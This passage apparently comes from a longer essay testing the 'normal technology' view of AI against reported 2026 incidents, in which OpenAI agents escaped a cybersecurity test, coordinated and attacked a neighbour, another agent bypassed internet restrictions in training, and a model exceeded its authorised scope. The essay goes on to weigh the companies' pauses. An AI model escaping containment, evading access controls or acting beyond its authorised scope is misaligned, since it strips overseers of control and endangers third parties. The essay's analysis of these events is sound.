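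The incident can be read as a familiar industrial failure. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented it. She thinks that talk of machines with intentions helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. Lawfare similarly says that warnings about dangerous AI can also advertise it. If Khlaaf is right, then so are Narayanan and Kapoor, who maintain that controlling AI is not technically hard.

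The response also supported the thesis's case for resilience. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because the US government had made companies limit the cybersecurity abilities of the best American ones. More than 40 organisations, led by Nvidia, then formed an alliance to share open defensive tools, though Platformer regards it mostly as lobbying.

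The incident can also be read as something new, because badly maintained machinery doesn't leave the building, coordinate with other machines and attack a neighbour. It also contradicts the claim that risks arise at deployment, since these agents were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and a route to the internet amounts to deploying it. But deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, before the products, customers and regulators that are supposed to slow it down are involved.

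The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses a term that the sociologist Charles Perrow coined for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. Calling an accident normal in this sense is little reassurance, since it means similar ones should be expected. In September, OpenAI found that another agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training.

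### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies did stop some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. After the September incident OpenAI halted other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

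For Narayanan and Kapoor, this is close to "immediate shutdown and redesign", because a system misbehaved in testing and the company kept it from customers. Voluntary pauses in research also have precedents. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on precautions.

But the AI companies, unlike the biologists, didn't stop until harm had occurred, and OpenAI's August pause didn't prevent the September incident. Cruise answered to a regulator that could revoke its licence, whereas American AI developers need no licence to train a model, and OpenAI wasn't obliged to publish as much as it did. The pauses therefore depended on the judgement of companies that were competing with one another.

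The pauses were also a speed limit that the thesis had not relied on. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI methods to advance quickly while slow adoption held back their effects, but here safety problems interrupted the development of the methods themselves. If such problems grow with capability, progress could be slower than either they or *AI 2027* assumed. METR's November figures showed no slowdown, but the newest model they covered, GPT-6 Astra, had come out in early September. Any lasting delay would appear first in the models that companies release in 2027.
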